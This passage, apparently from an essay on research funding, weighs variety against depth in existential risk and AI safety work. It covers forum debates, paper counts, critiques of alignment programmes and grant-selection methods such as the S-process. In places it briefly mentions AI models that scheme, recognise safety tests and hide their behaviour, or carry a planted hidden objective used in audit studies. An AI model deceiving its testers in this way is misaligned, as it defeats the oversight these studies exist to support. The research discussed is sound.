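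Futerman conceded that the statement was vague, and said it had to be vague for people with such different views to sign it. He then gave his own examples of what researchers could do, such as mapping how disasters cascade and looking for the best place to interrupt them, or studying how to reduce the power of the organisations that create the most risk. These suggestions are a better answer to quinn than the statement is, because a funder could accept one and reject another.

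Other critics suspected a hidden political aim. One argued that people who call for diversity on the forum usually want effective altruism to merge with left-wing movements, and that unorthodox, CSER-type researchers mainly wanted to fold the movement into Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group. This critic said that if differences were a strength, the field should also want more homophobes and more people who would like China to invade Taiwan. Futerman called the claim about Extinction Rebellion false, pointing to the range of signatories and to CSER research unrelated to climate protest. When someone else asked how the field might attract conservatives, he suggested developing a philosophy of risk reduction from the ideas of Edmund Burke.

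The critic had little evidence for the guess about motives, but the point about limits is good. Futerman agreed that he didn't want racists or homophobes in the field, and that deciding where to draw the line would be difficult. So the signatories need a further principle for deciding which differences help. A commenter who described CSER's internal discussions said that some unorthodox groups are much more activist than others and crowd out quieter kinds of dissent, and that much of CSER was indifferent to, or disagreed with, the unorthodox views outsiders knew it for. A foundation that funds a field's loudest critics may therefore make the field only slightly more varied.

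Oscar Delaney also worried about standards, pointing out that the more qualities a funder selects for, the less well it can select for each. He doubted that funders should prefer applicants from under-represented backgrounds who did worse in interviews and work trials, though he thought someone who did equally well after a harder start was probably more able. Futerman replied that the usual tests may measure the wrong things, and that he would give novelty more weight. He accepted that this meant less depth along the current orthodox research paths.

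Futerman thought funders could widen the field cheaply. His example was DEGREES, a programme whose geoengineering researchers all work in developing countries. He said it had built the largest such team in the world, and he believed it had done so for less than the budget of one existential risk fellowship programme in Cambridge. Delaney answered that applicants from rich countries have usually had more chances to develop research skills, so they can contribute sooner. Both could be right, since a cheaper programme can afford to train people for longer.

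John Halstead, who has studied climate change as an existential risk, saw a conflict between respecting peer-reviewed science and wanting radical democratic control. If most citizens were climate sceptics, a field that followed their wishes would have to ignore the science. Cremer and Kemp's separation of science from ethics is a partial answer, because scientists could estimate a risk and citizens could decide whether to accept that risk. But citizens who rejected the estimate would still be voting on the policy. Futerman isn't sure anyone counts as an expert on events that have never happened.

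### Methods, values, risks and people

Some of this argument is confused because "pluralism" can refer to variety in methods, in values, in the risks people study or in the people who study them. Researchers from ten countries could all use the same crop model, and philosophers from one Oxford college could disagree about why extinction is bad, so an argument for one kind of variety may not support another.

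Sparse evidence is a reason to use several methods. If a crop model and a history of past famines both suggest that the same regions would starve first, that is better evidence than two runs of the crop model. There is a different reason to include several ethical views, which is that people are unsure which is right, and even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle whether future people matter as much as present ones.

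Currie argues that an incomplete list of threats is a reason to study more risks. A team with conventional methods and values could do this, for example by asking experts in fifty fields which new technologies worry them. Studying more risks can also reduce depth more directly than including a wider range of values does, because a new threat may need its own specialists, while two colleagues with different ethics can often use the same model.

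One reason to involve a wider range of people is fairness, since everyone would bear the risks. Another is that people from different places may notice different problems. How much that helps depends on the question. A researcher's nationality should make little difference to an estimate of how much sunlight smoke blocks, but it could matter a lot in judging whether governments in Africa or South Asia would trust a plan to cool the planet. If a foundation recruits people from new countries but trains them all in the methods it already uses, it may make the field fairer while adding hardly any new ideas.

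### How concentrated the field is

The field's topics are already fairly varied. Jehn and colleagues found ten clusters of research, which cover AI, pandemics, climate change, food security, governance, transhumanism, risk management, reasoning about risk, emerging biotechnologies and the field's own foundations. The foundations and governance clusters were more dominant between 2000 and 2010, but publications have since spread more evenly. Researchers can also change topics quickly. In 2020 output on pandemics rose while output in every other cluster fell or stayed flat, perhaps because people switched to Covid-19.

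The review also gives some evidence about how far the founders' ideas still dominate. The foundational texts share many references with papers on AI, climate change and food security, but each remaining cluster overlaps most with a cluster other than the foundational one. Most newer work still links back to the founders, probably because it cites their definitions. This fits Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field has no well-known alternative definition, but is weaker support for their claim that one worldview shapes nearly everything.

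Funding was less evenly spread than papers. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI work received 59% of the total, although not all of it concerned existential risk.

The field's researchers are less varied than its topics. Jehn and colleagues found that they are concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that their gender balance is highly unequal. The advocates of pluralism are also concentrated in a few places. Nine of the eighteen signatories of the 2023 statement listed a British university, and seven of them were at Oxford or Cambridge.

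The search may exaggerate the dominance of English-speaking countries, because it used only English phrases. The clusters can't show how varied the field's methods or values are, since they group papers by shared references. The researchers also had a stake in the debate. Jehn signed the 2023 statement, and Kemp co-wrote both the review and *Democratising Risk*. But they published their data and code, so readers can check the counts.

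The field has not excluded its critics. A 2024 anthology of what Jehn and colleagues call the field's key texts reprints Currie's paper and the one by Cremer and Kemp. But one of the anthology's editors, SJ Beard, signed the statement on pluralism, so its editors may be more welcoming to critics than the field as a whole.

### Has unorthodox work found anything the field had missed?

Pluralists would have a stronger case if they could point to an important finding that orthodox researchers had overlooked. One candidate is the proposal to stop or delay dangerous AI. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp criticised Ord's *The Precipice* for recommending research on safer AI instead of moratoriums or democratic control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's older organisations, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Futerman, in his replies on the forum,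 bet that the field would have explored a pause much earlier if its members had been discussing geoengineering and AI together.

Cremer and Kemp argued for restraint before it was popular in the field, but they weren't the first to propose it. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed giving up some dangerous technologies. The field's founders knew of such proposals and thought them unrealistic. The disagreement was about what governments and companies could be persuaded to do. The founders may have been too pessimistic, or a pause may have become politically imaginable only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a public issue. Cremer and Kemp's early support for restraint isn't evidence that a pause would have worked.

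The danger that a second disaster could interrupt geoengineering is a weaker candidate for a problem the field missed. Seth Baum, who runs GCRI, analysed it with two co-authors in 2013, and climate scientists had already described the sudden warming that would follow. Baum was one of the field's early scholars, so the field hadn't overlooked the danger, even if its best-known books gave it little space.

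Research on food after a catastrophe took a newer approach. Researchers don't need to settle which disaster is most likely, because many of the same foods would help whether a war, an eruption or an asteroid had blocked the sunlight. Jehn and colleagues date the start of this cluster to 2015. But its papers share many references with the foundational texts, and nobody had to reject the founders' values to work on it, so it was new but not very heterodox.

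The best example of heterodox thinking that spread may be the founders' own concern about AI. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky began warning about it in the early 2000s, most computer scientists ignored them or thought the idea absurd. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their agreement doesn't prove the danger is real, and it came about through the work of people Cremer and Kemp now regard as the orthodoxy. Not all of the founders' unusual warnings gained as much support. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also warned about tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, and few researchers now treat those as a leading threat.

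## New and established research programmes in AI safety

In the early 2000s, hardly anyone did research on making AI safe. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at leading conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. A field can grow this fast by adding new approaches or by putting more people on existing ones.

### What the papers are about

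Silva's data come from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, which accepted 69,290 papers between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out papers that seemed to be about safety. A second model read those more closely, dropped the ones that treated safety as a side issue, and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 to one of 19 topics.

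Three topics account for 72% of the papers: *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model (35%); *red-teaming*, attacking models to find their weaknesses (19%); and *alignment training*, training models to behave as their developers intend (18%). Only 28 papers (1.3%) deal with the subjects closest to the field's public warnings: AI systems that scheme against their developers, ways to control such systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks.

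In the same data, the three largest of 20 topics in AI ethics (privacy, unfair allocation and social bias) account for 60% of that field's papers, so AI safety, at 72%, is more concentrated, but not enormously. The 72% depends on how Silva divided the field into topics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) splits interpretability into 14 programmes, some of which have little in common apart from studying the model's internals.

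Silva's count of conference papers also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Silva found two papers on control in six years, whereas Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on it from 2025 alone, including forum posts. The count is therefore better evidence of what academic conferences publish than of how safety researchers spend their time.

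The judgement of whether safety was central to a paper is the least reliable part of the data. When Silva had another model repeat this judgement, its answers matched the original ones for 85% of papers, but many of those would have matched by chance.

### Where the people are

Arb Research estimated how many people work full-time on each programme. These are some of its figures.

| Programme | What its researchers do | Full-time workers |
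|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust current models towards better behaviour | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the computations inside a model | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into meaningful parts | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools for looking inside models on specific safety problems | 30–60 |
| Control | Get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
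| Neglected approaches | Test overlooked ideas at the company AE Studio | 15 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds form shared concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 3 |

The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, aren't specialists in most of the subjects and used only public information. Some researchers also appear under several programmes. But no plausible error would explain the difference between 500 people and three. The reviewers also admit that they mostly found work already clear enough to write a paper about. A vague new idea that someone has discussed only with friends wouldn't appear, so the field may be somewhat more varied than the list suggests.

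Iterative alignment is so large partly because most of the AI industry pays for it. Companies have a commercial reason to fund it, since customers want a model that does what they ask. A foundation can't move those 500 people to another programme, but it can choose how to spread the much smaller number of researchers who depend on grants.

The size of iterative alignment still matters to a foundation because so many people rely on similar assumptions. In Arb Research's summary, language models might become generally intelligent without seeming very dangerous, progress will be fairly smooth, and a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Training a model to do what people want should also teach it to avoid what they don't want. Not everyone who does this work believes all of these assumptions, but if one is false, hundreds of people's work could fail for the same reason,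 like the twenty grants that all depended on one view of how companies would build AI.

The neglected programmes in AI safety are often the older ones. Agent Foundations, the theoretical programme for which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received its much-debated grants, was among the field's earliest. Silva classed 37 papers, or 1.7%, as Agent Foundations work. A funder who wants to support a minority view in AI safety may therefore be funding ideas that date from 2013. Whether that is wise depends on why researchers left the programme. They may have found the problems too hard, or decided that a theory of ideal agents had little to do with the language models that companies were building.

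### Two fields that rarely meet

AI ethics is the study of how AI systems, usually ones already in use, harm people and groups, for example through discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI ethics researchers seldom work with AI safety researchers, although both want AI companies to be more careful.

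Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and fewer than 10% used both. They then mapped co-authorship and report that 83% of collaborations were between people from the same camp.

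The separation is real but probably smaller than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the data, 51% had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection is fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 86% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", so it mostly reflects how co-author networks are built. The length of the chains is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

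Critics outside AI safety blame its origins. Silva, drawing on earlier work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the field as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping funding sources. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's data, 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers study people, eight mention race, and none names Black communities.

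This is partly because of how Silva sorted the papers, since a study of racial bias in a language model normally counted as ethics. Silva therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers about race, whatever their field, and found three that described the harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, harmed speakers of African American English. Safety researchers use both techniques, so they could have learned about a fault in their own methods from work in the other field.

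Engineers and ethicists each have a reason for keeping their distance from each other. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in a model, and ethicists complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, think some of the conflict would remain even if researchers all read each other's papers, because they use the word "alignment" for different goals. Some want a system that reliably does what its developers intend. Others want systems that don't worsen social problems, or systems that won't try to take over. Progress towards one goal can set back another. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer falsehoods is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent. Someone who fears a takeover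 may not want more competent systems until specific safeguards against a takeover exist.

Jha and colleagues want separate reviewers and conferences for different goals, whereas Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed panels. Separate reviewers would probably protect a small programme better, since a panel that doesn't share its goal has little reason to accept its papers. But then no outsiders would be there to point out problems like the one with African American English. This would matter less if groups with separate goals still tested their methods together, because people who disagree about what an AI system should be for can still learn from the same evidence about whether a filter works.

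### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who works on natural abstractions, makes a harsher complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most alignment researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on over problems that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

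He explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when it could mislead its overseers. She learns how hard the problem is, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. He soon has some modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but not whether it makes anyone safer.

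In O'Connor's simulation, risky laboratories spread when a few of them succeeded spectacularly and trained successors. Wentworth's story is about problems where nobody has succeeded yet. If the first success takes 25 years, there are no famous winners until then, and people like Alice leave without students to continue their work.

Wentworth thinks AI companies add to the bias. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory seems to allow fast development. Wentworth also thinks newcomers often glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier within seconds. They then find a justification, such as the hope that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

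He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks attract fairly typical science students who lack the skill to tackle the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a PhD and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

Wentworth mostly assumes that researchers are working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He concedes that his story about Alice and Bob would be equally true if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. So the story can explain why a field would drift towards tractable work, but can't show that the drift is a mistake.

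One reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because effort should go where it can achieve something. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of trainees in one major programme, and repeated interpretability researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the post insightful but doubted that researchers must always aim straight at the central problem, since someone with good taste who follows their curiosity can also do great alignment work.

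Wei Dai made a related argument in a 2025 post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and governments can understand it well enough that they won't release a system until it is solved, and *illegible* if it is obscure enough that they may release the system anyway. Dai argues that work on legible problems can have little value or even do harm, because solving them leads companies to release a system sooner, while its illegible problems remain.

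Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it solves the legible problems, which will take six years. The illegible problems need ten years of work, so four years of that work will remain at release. If new recruits help solve the legible problems in four years, the company will release the system two years earlier, with six years of work on the illegible problems remaining.

Dai's argument is stronger than Wentworth's in one way, because it implies that a researcher like Bob could be doing harm even if his work succeeds. But it depends on companies waiting for solutions before they release a system. If competition would push them to release it in four years regardless, solving the legible problems by then would make it safer and do no harm. Dai also sees value in explaining an illegible problem so clearly that leaders can no longer ignore it. A funder could support this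 without believing that anyone will solve the problem soon.

Defenders of work on current systems have a more basic reply to both writers, that progress comes from feedback. A researcher who tries an idea on a real model may learn within weeks that it fails, while a theorist reasoning about systems that don't exist yet may spend ten years on a mistake. Kuhn's anomalies and the discovery that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory both depended on measurements, and there are very few measurements to test a theory of future AI against.

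Feedback can also mislead. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research has to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't do something harmful, even under pressure. An advanced model might recognise a safety test and hide what it would otherwise do, so a good result could come from a safe system or a deceptive one. Experiments therefore give better feedback on faults that a model cannot hide or has no reason to hide. People who expect dangerous AI to resemble today's systems will trust such experiments more than people who expect it to deceive its testers.

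### Too cautious or too credulous?

Wentworth thinks the field avoids ambitious work, but some evidence supports the opposite complaint, that it is too credulous about ambitious new ideas. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only judge. Even so, a field that seldom checks its results can become enthusiastic about ideas that don't work.

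*Sparse autoencoders*, the main tool of sparse coding, may be an example. At any moment, the activity inside a language model is a long list of numbers, and each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one concept, so they could look for concepts such as deception directly. The idea quickly became popular. Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding in 2025, compared with 33 on reverse engineering.

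By then there were serious doubts about autoencoders. One group reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a problem if the features are supposed to be the model's real concepts. Another found that autoencoders produce interpretable features even from a model with random settings, which has learned nothing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler tool at recognising harmful requests, and said it would give autoencoder research lower priority.

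Late that year the same team, led by Neel Nanda, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models in detail, but now proposed to start from specific safety problems, use the simplest tool that might work, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. In one example of such a task, from an earlier study that Arb Research groups with this approach, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded.

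This case is fairly encouraging for people who favour depth. After investing years in the programme, the team could have kept adjusting its autoencoders, as astronomers kept looking for the planet Vulcan. Instead it compared them with a simple alternative and published the result. An outsider could have predicted that autoencoders would disappoint, but it took people who could build them well to show that poor implementation wasn't the only reason.

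The team's change of direction didn't persuade everyone. In Arb Research's figures, reverse engineering still had several times as many people working on it as pragmatic interpretability. Leo Gao published a defence of the ambitious aim soon after Nanda's team gave it up. If the ambitious programme needs another ten years, its poor results so far are weak evidence about its prospects, but people could make the same argument for a programme that will never work.

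Wentworth could also see the pragmatic turn as another move towards problems that are easy to study. A hidden objective that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that a powerful system developed by itself and has reasons to conceal. Nanda's team could reply that without some such test, nobody could tell whether an ambitious theory was making progress. The most helpful evidence would show whether success at finding planted objectives predicts success at finding ones that arise naturally, but researchers can get it only when they find natural cases to test.

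### Looking for novelty on purpose

Several organisations have tried to bring new approaches into AI safety. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted Refine, a three-month incubator for people who wanted to develop their own alignment theories. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, thought the field needed more varied theories. The programme ran only once. Three months is long enough to write down an unusual idea and hear the obvious objections, but if theoretical work depends on long sequences of steps, as Soares believes, it is far too short to show whether the idea is any good.

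PIBBSS, founded at about the same time, brought in researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience and physics, and paired them with people who knew AI safety. The newcomers use methods they have already mastered, which avoids part of the usual penalty for changing fields. One of them was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who worked with the physicist Paul Riechers on *computational mechanics*, a theory of what any system must keep track of to predict what comes next. They and their colleagues trained a small language model on sequences with a known structure, and found the predicted geometric pattern inside the model.

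Their organisation, Simplex, is now one of the main groups in its line of research. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work in this area, with funding from Coefficient Giving and others. Silva's definitions class their work as interpretability, so a programme meant to diversify the field added people to its most crowded topic. But they brought a theory that almost nobody else in interpretability was using. Counts of papers by topic don't measure this kind of variety, which may be more valuable than a new topic studied with the usual methods.

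AE Studio, a software company, funds its own search for overlooked ideas in any area. It builds quick prototypes and lends engineers to theorists who need them. It particularly wants methods with a "negative alignment tax". An *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safer. A method with a negative tax would make the system both safer and more capable, so companies would adopt it willingly.

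One of its ideas is *self-other overlap*, which trains a model to represent itself and other people more similarly. The method draws on research on empathy, and the company reports that it made models deceive less in simple tests. Arb Research lists some of this work alongside mainstream research on shaping a model's character, which suggests that an unusual idea can become part of an established programme once there is an experiment to discuss.

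AE Studio's search favours ideas that make AI more capable, but as Jha and colleagues point out, people who fear an AI takeover may regard greater capability as a danger. The search would also pass over a method that made systems much safer but slower, even though a government might be willing to require it.

Government money has made larger efforts possible. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with partners that included the Canadian government, charities and AI companies. It began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and the project had announced its first 60 grants. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory, economics and cognitive science, and said it had chosen areas it considered underrated.

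Open Philanthropy's call for technical research earlier in 2025 was bigger, offering $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of about $1.9 million each. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, including attacks on their safeguards, tests of whether they fake good behaviour, and tools for monitoring their internal activity. The list also included theoretical work, and one area was for "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

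The two funders were looking for different kinds of novelty. Open Philanthropy mostly named problems that the field already recognised and invited more people to work on them. The Alignment Project relied more on researchers from other disciplines to see the problem differently. A complexity theorist may prove a result that no interpretability researcher would have thought to look for. But newcomers also need help finding the part of the problem where their methods apply.

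It is too early to judge either by its results, and doing so may stay difficult because none of these efforts had a comparison group. If a PIBBSS fellow does good work, the programme may have brought a new idea into the field, or it may have recruited someone who would have joined anyway. A funder could learn more by checking, a few years later, what the applicants it narrowly rejected went on to do.

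### What cheap AI labour would change

Many of these choices between depth and variety exist because there are so few researchers. If AI systems could do alignment research, a funder might be able to try every plausible idea. Wentworth considers the hope that AI will solve the hard problems one of the excuses people use to avoid them. Arb Research estimated that few people were working directly on automating alignment research in 2025, with 2 to 20 working on getting weaker models to supervise stronger ones and 1 to 10 on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems.

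Whether cheap labour would widen the search depends on the cost of checking results. Suppose a funder has 1,000 untested ideas, of which 1% are sound. Testing each idea costs $100,000 if people do it, or $5,000 if an AI system does. A sound idea always looks promising in a test. On an easily measured problem, 10% of the unsound ideas also look promising, and an expert can check each promising result for $20,000. On a hard-to-measure problem, half the unsound ideas look promising, and each check costs $200,000.

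| Problem | Who runs the tests | Cost of testing | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to measure | People | $100 million | $2.2 million | $102 million |
| Easy to measure | AI | $5 million | $2.2 million | $7 million |
| Hard to measure | People | $100 million | $101 million | $201 million |
| Hard to measure | AI | $5 million | $101 million | $106 million |

AI labour cuts the cost of finding the ten sound ideas by 93% for the easily measured problem, but by only 47% for the one that is hard to measure. The hard problem used to cost about twice as much as the easy one, and now costs about 15 times as much. A funder who compares successes per dollar would therefore move even more money towards measurable problems, although wide search had become cheaper for both kinds.

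Early evidence suggests that judgement will remain the main constraint on research for a while. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and the authors may have been especially strict about their own questions. But they knew the questions well enough to judge the answers. A funder that receives a thousand such papers on unfamiliar theories will struggle to find reviewers with that knowledge.

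A wide search also requires varied ideas. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of language models, found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. A thousand copies of one model could therefore explore fewer ideas than a few dozen people with different training would. *Great Models Think Alike*, also from 2025, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it risky to use one model to check another.

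A funder could get more varied research from AI systems by giving them ideas from people who disagree and asking each system to develop one theory in depth. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda might then have a hundred AI assistants. They would still have to read what the assistants produced, so the funder might help such a programme more by training a few more people to understand it.

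## How funders can select unorthodox proposals

A foundation that wants to support unorthodox research still has to choose among proposals, most of which are probably wrong. Even if its reviewers are open-minded, the rule it uses to combine their opinions can exclude unusual ideas.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. All three give the conventional proposal a 6. The unorthodox one gets 9, 3 and 3, which averages 5, so a panel with money for one grant picks the conventional proposal. The average is the same whether the 9 came from the only reviewer who understood the idea or from one who missed a fatal flaw.

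Averaging reviewers' scores helps because their random errors tend to cancel out. Franzoni and colleagues point out that this requires many independent reviewers, which funders rarely have. The NIH advises four per proposal, and reviewers with the same training often make the same mistakes. Panels that must reach agreement may also follow their most influential member. Franzoni and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that averaging and consensus both work against risky proposals because reviewers disagree most about them.

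A funder could keep averaging reviewers' assessments but ask each reviewer for two numbers, the project's chance of success and the value of that success. Part of the problem is that a single score out of 10 can't show that one success would be worth 25 times as much as another. Suppose a conventional project would certainly produce 4 units of benefit, while an unorthodox one would produce 100 if it worked. If three reviewers put the unorthodox project's chance of success at 10%, 2% and 2%, its expected values are 10, 2 and 2. These average about 4.7, so the unorthodox project ranks higher even with averaging.

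Panels organised by discipline create another obstacle. Franzoni and her co-authors cite a study of more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council, which found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. Another study found that a British engineering funder penalised teams whose members had worked across several fields. The teams of this kind that it did fund were more successful afterwards, as one would expect if the funder had held them to a higher standard.

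### One enthusiast is enough

A funder can instead support any proposal that one reviewer strongly favours. The simplest version is a *gold card*, which lets a reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. Too few funders had used gold cards by 2021 for anyone to study the results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more elaborate method called the *S-process*, where the S stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

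First, a group of "recommenders" read the applications and discuss them over several meetings. Each recommender states how valuable successive dollars would be to each applicant. In an earlier version of the software, they entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between. The funder similarly states how much he values letting each recommender direct more money. The software then simulates how the recommenders would spend their budgets. The recommenders can revise their numbers as they talk, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

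Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each, and four projects need $100,000 each. All three recommenders value a dollar given to any of the three conventional projects at 6. One recommender values a dollar given to the unorthodox project at 9, and the other two value it at 3. If they pooled their money and averaged their values, the unorthodox project would average 5 and get nothing. In the S-process, the recommender who favors it can fund it fully, even though the other two rank it last and fund two conventional projects instead.

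That assumes the last dollar does as much good as the first. If the enthusiast thinks the value of a dollar to the unorthodox project falls steadily from 9 to 0 over $100,000, she will stop at about $33,000, where another dollar is worth 6, the same as at a conventional project. But if the applicant persuades her that the project could use $200,000, she will give it about $67,000. The process therefore favors applicants with plausible plans for spending more over a lone theorist who needs only a salary.

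The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants and pledges worth $34.33 million. Six of the twelve recommenders worked in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. Of the 88 recommendations, 33 received money from only one track and nine from all three. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, was recommended for $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from the Freedom Track. A zero from the other tracks doesn't necessarily mean their recommenders disliked a project, since a recommender who sees that someone else will fund it can save money for another applicant.

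The fund also gives some weight to broad, moderate support. It creates a simulated recommender whose values are an equally weighted average of everyone's (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025 this simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

Other donors can use the recommenders' numbers too. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have allocated another $5 million. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, wasn't on the main list but would have received $580,000. A second foundation can use these figures to support the next-best projects instead of duplicating the first one's choices as the two foundations did in the ten-researcher example.

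But one person's money and judgement still shape the whole process. In 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, while the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the money went to AI. Funders using a rule that favours enthusiasts can find unusual projects within a field and still neglect other fields.

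It also does little to stop harmful projects. Suppose each of six independent reviewers has a one-in-six chance of wanting to fund a project. The chance that at least one does is 67%. Requiring two supporters lowers the chance to 26%, and requiring four lowers it to just under 1%. These figures are the same for a brilliant idea that few people appreciate and a dangerous one whose risks few people notice, so changing the number of supporters required can't separate the two.

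The fund lets recommenders publicly disendorse a grant, but this doesn't block it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a $667,000 recommendation in 2025 despite at least two disendorsements. A funder worried about the unilateralist's curse could let one enthusiast decide whether an idea is promising and have separate reviewers decide whether it is safe. The funder could require these reviewers to name a specific way the project might cause harm, so that the most pessimistic of them can't block everything.

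### Giving individuals their own budgets

In *regranting*, a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets them make grants without a panel's approval. They can act quickly and use knowledge that is hard to put in an application, such as how a young researcher responds to criticism, but they may also give the money to their friends.

Staff who are free to fund risky research don't necessarily do so. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme officers fund exploratory research without outside review. Franzoni and colleagues describe an evaluation that found the officers regularly used only a small part of the money available, although some of the projects they funded had transformative results. The evaluators concluded that the officers disliked risk or that the foundation didn't reward them for taking it. A funder that delegates its budget therefore has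 to reassure the people choosing projects that an honest failure won't count against them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, which individual grantmakers award before the main round, allow a rough comparison between quick decisions and a panel's. In 2024, organisations that the main round went on to recommend had already received about $4.8 million in these grants. Of that, $0.85 million, or 18%, exceeded what the recommenders later thought the organisations should get. Over half of the excess went to one laboratory at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 and was later recommended for $32,000. In 2025 the excess was about 8%.

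The later decision isn't necessarily better, and the recommenders could see the earlier grants. The totals also leave out organisations that received a speculation grant but no later recommendation, and the two methods would have disagreed most about these. So the figures show that the methods often agreed, but give little evidence about which one found better research.

The best-known failure of regranting came from relying on a single source of money and had little to do with how people chose grants. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave dozens of people their own budgets to make grants independently. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

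### Drawing lots

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't reliably rank the others.

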